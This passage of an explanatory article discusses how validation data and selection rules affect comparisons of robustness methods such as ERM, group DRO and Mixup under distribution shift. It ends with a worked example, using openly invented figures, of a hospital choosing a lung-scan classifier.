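Hanselle and colleagues do not report error rates on clean CIFAR-10 images. The closest measure they report is cross-entropy on clean validation images, which was 0.201 for ERM and between 0.176 and 0.198 for the other 31 combinations. These lower values don't show that the combinations preserved accuracy, because cross-entropy can fall when a network becomes less overconfident, without getting more answers right. Each combination's figure is also the lowest from several settings, whereas ERM had no settings to tune. The researchers had already excluded strong settings because they did more harm than good on validation data.

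On the preference data, no method at any strength lowered cross-entropy on familiar data by more than 0.0001. Hanselle and colleagues therefore allowed only strengths that raised that cross-entropy by at most 5%. A developer could set a similar limit on the loss of accuracy.

The appendices do give average accuracy for Waterbirds. ERM averaged 91.0%, group DRO 93.1%, and a setting between the two 93.3%. Their worst-group accuracies were 76.6%, 79.7% and 82.4%, respectively. The average probably rose because unusual combinations of bird and background are much more common in the test set than in the training set. The increase doesn't show that accuracy would rise on data with the training mixture.

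Training length can also distort how much accuracy a method appears to gain or lose. With 25% of labels wrong, Mixup beat ERM by 1.8 percentage points after 60 passes through the data and by 7.2 points after 180. When Hanselle and colleagues chose the length of each run on validation data, the advantage was 1.9 points, so most of the 7.2-point gap came from training ERM for too long. Stopping every method early would bias the comparison the other way, because the ranking of the methods after 20 passes was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180.

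Finally, there is a cost in computing. One pass took about 7 seconds with ERM and 25 seconds with the three-step attack.

### Why validation data matter so much

A method that gains ten points under a shift and loses half a point on clean data will always look worse than ERM on clean validation data. How much this matters depends on how much the shift changes the ranking. The next table shows the error of the chosen combinations, averaged over three runs by Hanselle and colleagues.

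| Corruption under test | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other corruptions | Chosen on the same corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

Noise accounts for about 63% of the improvement from using other corruptions instead of clean images to choose a method. The gain was small for weather and digital changes, and in one of the three runs clean images led to a slightly better choice. Mild examples of a shift can also help. Methods chosen on the mildest corruptions had 27.5% error on the most severe ones, compared with 41.8% for methods chosen on clean images.

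Earlier research had already shown how much selection matters in domain generalisation, where models train on several sources of data, called domains, and are tested on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms, including group DRO and a form of Mixup. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every algorithm on each test and trained 45,900 networks in all. ERM did at least as well as the best published results. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method, though part of that gain came from using a larger network than most earlier studies. A later version of the paper tested fourteen algorithms and found none that beat ERM by more than one point under equal conditions.

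They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that each rule makes an assumption. Validating on held-out examples from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them. Holding out one whole training domain at a time assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains as they differ from one another. Validating on the new domain needs no such assumption but requires data from that domain.

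Validating on whole domains left out of training does not reliably lead to better choices than ordinary validation. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image datasets and then tested it unchanged on two others. The rule took the 16 best of 64 settings by ordinary validation, then picked the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on left-out domains. It changed accuracy by +0.1 points compared with ordinary validation alone (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). Its choices scored higher than those of ordinary validation on left-out domains in all 14 tests, but were more accurate on the new domain in only five.

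This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result. Zaveri varied ordinary settings such as the learning rate and dropout, and on the two development datasets ordinary validation came within about a point of the best setting on average. Hanselle and colleagues chose between methods whose errors under corruption differed by up to nine points. Their corruptions also share features, such as damage to fine detail, while a new domain may have little in common with the old ones.

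ERM remains a strong baseline, though it does not always win. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of signals such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits their results for sentiment analysis (66.6% for the best method against 65.6% for ERM) but not for diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates these gains. The best method also varied by task, and one that led on several tests with kitchen videos came last on motor faults.

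Researchers disagree about whether to validate a model on data from the new domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends this as realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little of that data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that it leaks information about the test data and recommends testing on several new domains. The first argument is stronger for a developer who will deploy to one known domain, provided that validation and the final test use different examples.

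Rare groups need their own validation measure. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites a drop of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers chose models by average accuracy.

### A worked choice for a medical classifier

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that detects lung tumours in scans. It has 20,000 labelled scans from three scanners, one scan per patient. About 5% of the labels are wrong, and 400 scans come from patients with a rare disease whose scars can look like tumours. The hospital is about to install a new scanner and already has 600 labelled scans from it.

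The hospital tries generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss, to handle the wrong labels. It tries group DRO for the rare patients, which is possible because their records include the disease. For the new scanner, it tries noise injection, in case the images are grainier, and Wasserstein DRO, which covers a wider range of small changes. Neither protects well against a change in contrast. The hospital tests each method alone before combining any, because the robust loss gives less weight to a scan of a scarred lung that the model fits badly, while group DRO gives it more.

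It holds out 4,000 scans of other patients and 200 of rare patients from the old scanners, plus all 600 scans from the new one. It uses half of each set to choose a method and the other half for a final test. Holding out more scans of rare patients would make the test more precise but leave fewer than 200 for training. Experts relabel every held-out scan, because if the original readers often mistook scars for tumours, a classifier that repeats their mistake would score well on their labels.

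Before seeing any results, the hospital decides to rule out a method if, compared with ERM,

1. clean accuracy falls by more than 1.5 points;
2. accuracy falls on the rare patients or the new scanner;
3. the error rate rises among the 80% of new-scanner scans on which the model is most confident, since doctors will read only the rest.

It weights clean accuracy by the original mixture of patients, tunes the training length for each method, and averages five runs. It also reports missed tumours and false alarms separately, because a missed tumour does more harm.

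| Method (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Rare patients | New scanner | Error on confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 70% | 81% | 12% |
| Robust loss | 92.4% | 62% | 81% | 12% |
| Group DRO | 91.2% | 79% | 81% | 12% |
| Noise injection | 91.7% | 70% | 87% | 7% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 88.9% | 71% | 88% | 7% |
| Group DRO and noise | 91.0% | 78% | 87% | 7% |
| Group DRO, noise and label smoothing | 91.4% | 78% | 87% | 13% |

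The robust loss has the highest clean accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at that column would choose it. But it fails on the rare patients, getting eight more of the 100 wrong than ERM does. If it gets 10 patients wrong whom ERM gets right, and 2 right whom ERM gets wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the drop in accuracy is probably real. Wasserstein DRO lowers clean accuracy too much. Adding label smoothing raises clean accuracy slightly but makes the confident answers less reliable.

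Combining group DRO with noise keeps nearly all the gains of each, so neither is redundant. Per 1,000 scans, the combination makes 10 more mistakes than ERM on the old scanners and 60 fewer on the new ones. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if more than one seventh of the scans come from the new scanners. If fewer do, the reason to use the combination is its benefit for rare patients.

The hospital then runs the chosen model and the ERM model once each on the final test scans. If the gain on rare patients disappears there, the hospital should report that result and collect new scans before choosing again, because using the same scans to choose another method would turn them into validation data.
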